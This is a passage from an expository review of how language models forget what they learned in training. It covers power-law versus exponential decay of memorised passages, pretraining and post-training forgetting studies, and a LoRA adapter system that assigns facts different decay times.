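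Forgetting can still be described as a power law in one sense. If the log-probability falls in a straight line against the logarithm of age, the probability itself falls as a power of age until it returns to its level before the passage appeared. The description therefore depends on whether memory is measured by probability or log-probability. This matters because Chang and colleagues extend the straight line to the point where the gain in log-probability reaches zero, and infer that a fact must reappear before then for the model to accumulate enough gain to learn it. If the gain itself followed a power law, it would never quite reach zero.

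The straight line also fits only approximately. It explained more than 80% of the variation for exact wording and paraphrases, and more than 65% for conclusions that combined several sentences. Models forgot faster when they had seen identical copies of a passage instead of paraphrases, and when each training step used fewer examples.

Later work used real documents. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, substituting in thousands of extra documents, most of them scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. They chose each document by coin flip from a matched pair and kept the other as a control. They could compare the resulting model with the official one, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the substitutions.

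At the end of training, a single exposure to a document made each of its tokens only about 2% more probable on average, too little to identify most documents reliably. The effect had been stronger soon after the exposure. It fell to 68% of its highest measured value after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

No simple curve fits these three figures exactly. If we fit curves to the first two figures, using the middle of each range, an exponential predicts 9% for the third, a logarithmic decline 14% and a power law 24%. The actual figure is 19%, so forgetting slowed with age, but less than a power law predicts.

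The falling learning rate makes the curve harder to interpret, because later updates were smaller and did less damage. It can also hide forgetting. Documents from early in the run started with a strong trace and kept 21% of it, while those from near the end started with a weak trace and kept 82%. Both groups therefore had nearly the same trace at the end of training, although the early documents had lost much more of theirs.

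*Octen-WebGR*, a 2026 study of a model that answers search queries with web addresses, measured the age of a memory by adding up the learning rates of all the updates since the model last saw a query and its address. The right address stayed among the top ten answers until this sum reached about 0.29. The model had forgotten half of the addresses by 0.42 and practically all of them by 0.56, so recall fell fairly sharply on this scale. The number of steps was a poor guide to forgetting, because thousands of steps at a very low learning rate did little harm. Training didn't shrink the weights apart from these updates, so interference from later updates must have caused the forgetting.

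Forgetting during fine-tuning also tends to be fast at first and slower later. In a series of tasks that *FOREVER* (2026) analyses, the early rate was about seven times the later one. This rules out a constant rate of loss but is consistent with exponential, logarithmic and power-law curves. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports that the trace of the prompt a model is currently reading fades almost as a power law, but that trace is in the model's activations, not its weights.

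### Forgetting in widely used models

Standard training methods for public models cause much less forgetting than many laboratory experiments suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or a specialist. It covered nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions.

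They tracked each question separately because an average can hide losses. If a model forgets the answers to 15% of the questions and learns the answers to another 5%, its score falls by only 10 points. They also corrected for guessing. With four options per question, a model that scores 80% has probably guessed the right answer to about 7% of the questions, and it will later get some of these wrong without having forgotten anything.

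Most forgetting was low to moderate, and it was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training on instructions or step-by-step reasoning often improved performance in mathematics and logic. Larger models usually forgot less. Merging the weights of different models didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

Some of these apparent losses may reflect changes in how models answer rather than lost knowledge. Models specialised for programming, for example, sometimes added code after their response to an ordinary question, which made the answer hard to extract. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that a model retains but no longer gives in response to the question. Banaei and colleagues' results suggest that post-training preserves many traces of earlier training. In their model, 89% of the average effect of a single exposure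 remained after the complete official post-training.

### Choosing how long each fact lasts

A model can also forget by design. An assistant should remember a user's profession for years but not last week's breakfast. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, built a system at Samsung that gives different facts different decay rates. It stores the facts in an adapter, a set of LoRA weights attached to a frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

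The adapter has 32 columns of weights in each layer. Each type of fact uses two of them, so there are 496 possible pairs. The weights in each column decay exponentially, and each column has its own decay time.

A small controller network determines whether to store a fact, how strongly, and with which of five decay times, from 25 to 20,000 days. After 100 days, a column with the shortest decay time keeps 2% of its strength, and one with the longest keeps 99.5%. A second adapter reads the stored weights and outputs "Unknown" when the trace is too weak.

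Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested the system on 15 simulated users, with questions about facts that were still valid and facts that had expired. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over five kinds of fact, such as stable facts and passing events.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best method designed only to prevent forgetting | 0.42 |
| Same decay time for all columns | 0.48 |
| Retrieving stored text, with similar computing power | 0.50 |
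| Separate decay times, system chooses the columns | 0.56 |
| Separate decay times, ideal choice of columns | 0.60 |
| Ideal columns, controller replaced by rules that know how long each fact stays valid | 0.65 |

The method designed only to prevent forgetting recalled 82% of the valid facts but never detected that a fact had expired. Separate decay times allowed the system to do both, but it scored only about 0.40 on stable facts because many facts share columns. When a short-lived fact uses a column that already holds a stable one, the new decay time replaces the old, and the stable fact fades too. Always keeping the longer decay time made stable facts easier to recall but reduced the overall score to 0.45, because expired facts also remained. Separate columns for stable facts raised the score from 0.60 to 0.63 but doubled the size of the adapter.

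Another AI model generated the users' histories, and in the main test placeholders such as "FRUIT_4" replaced real words. The scores were similar with ordinary sentences, at 0.54 and 0.60. The test therefore shows that a language model's weights can hold memories with different lifetimes, but not how well the controller would judge real people's habits. Each trace decays exponentially unless the system renews it. A mixture of many decay times could produce a power law on average, as it does with fast and slow synapses, but Vijayvargiya and Lokesh designed their mixture to make facts expire at the right time.
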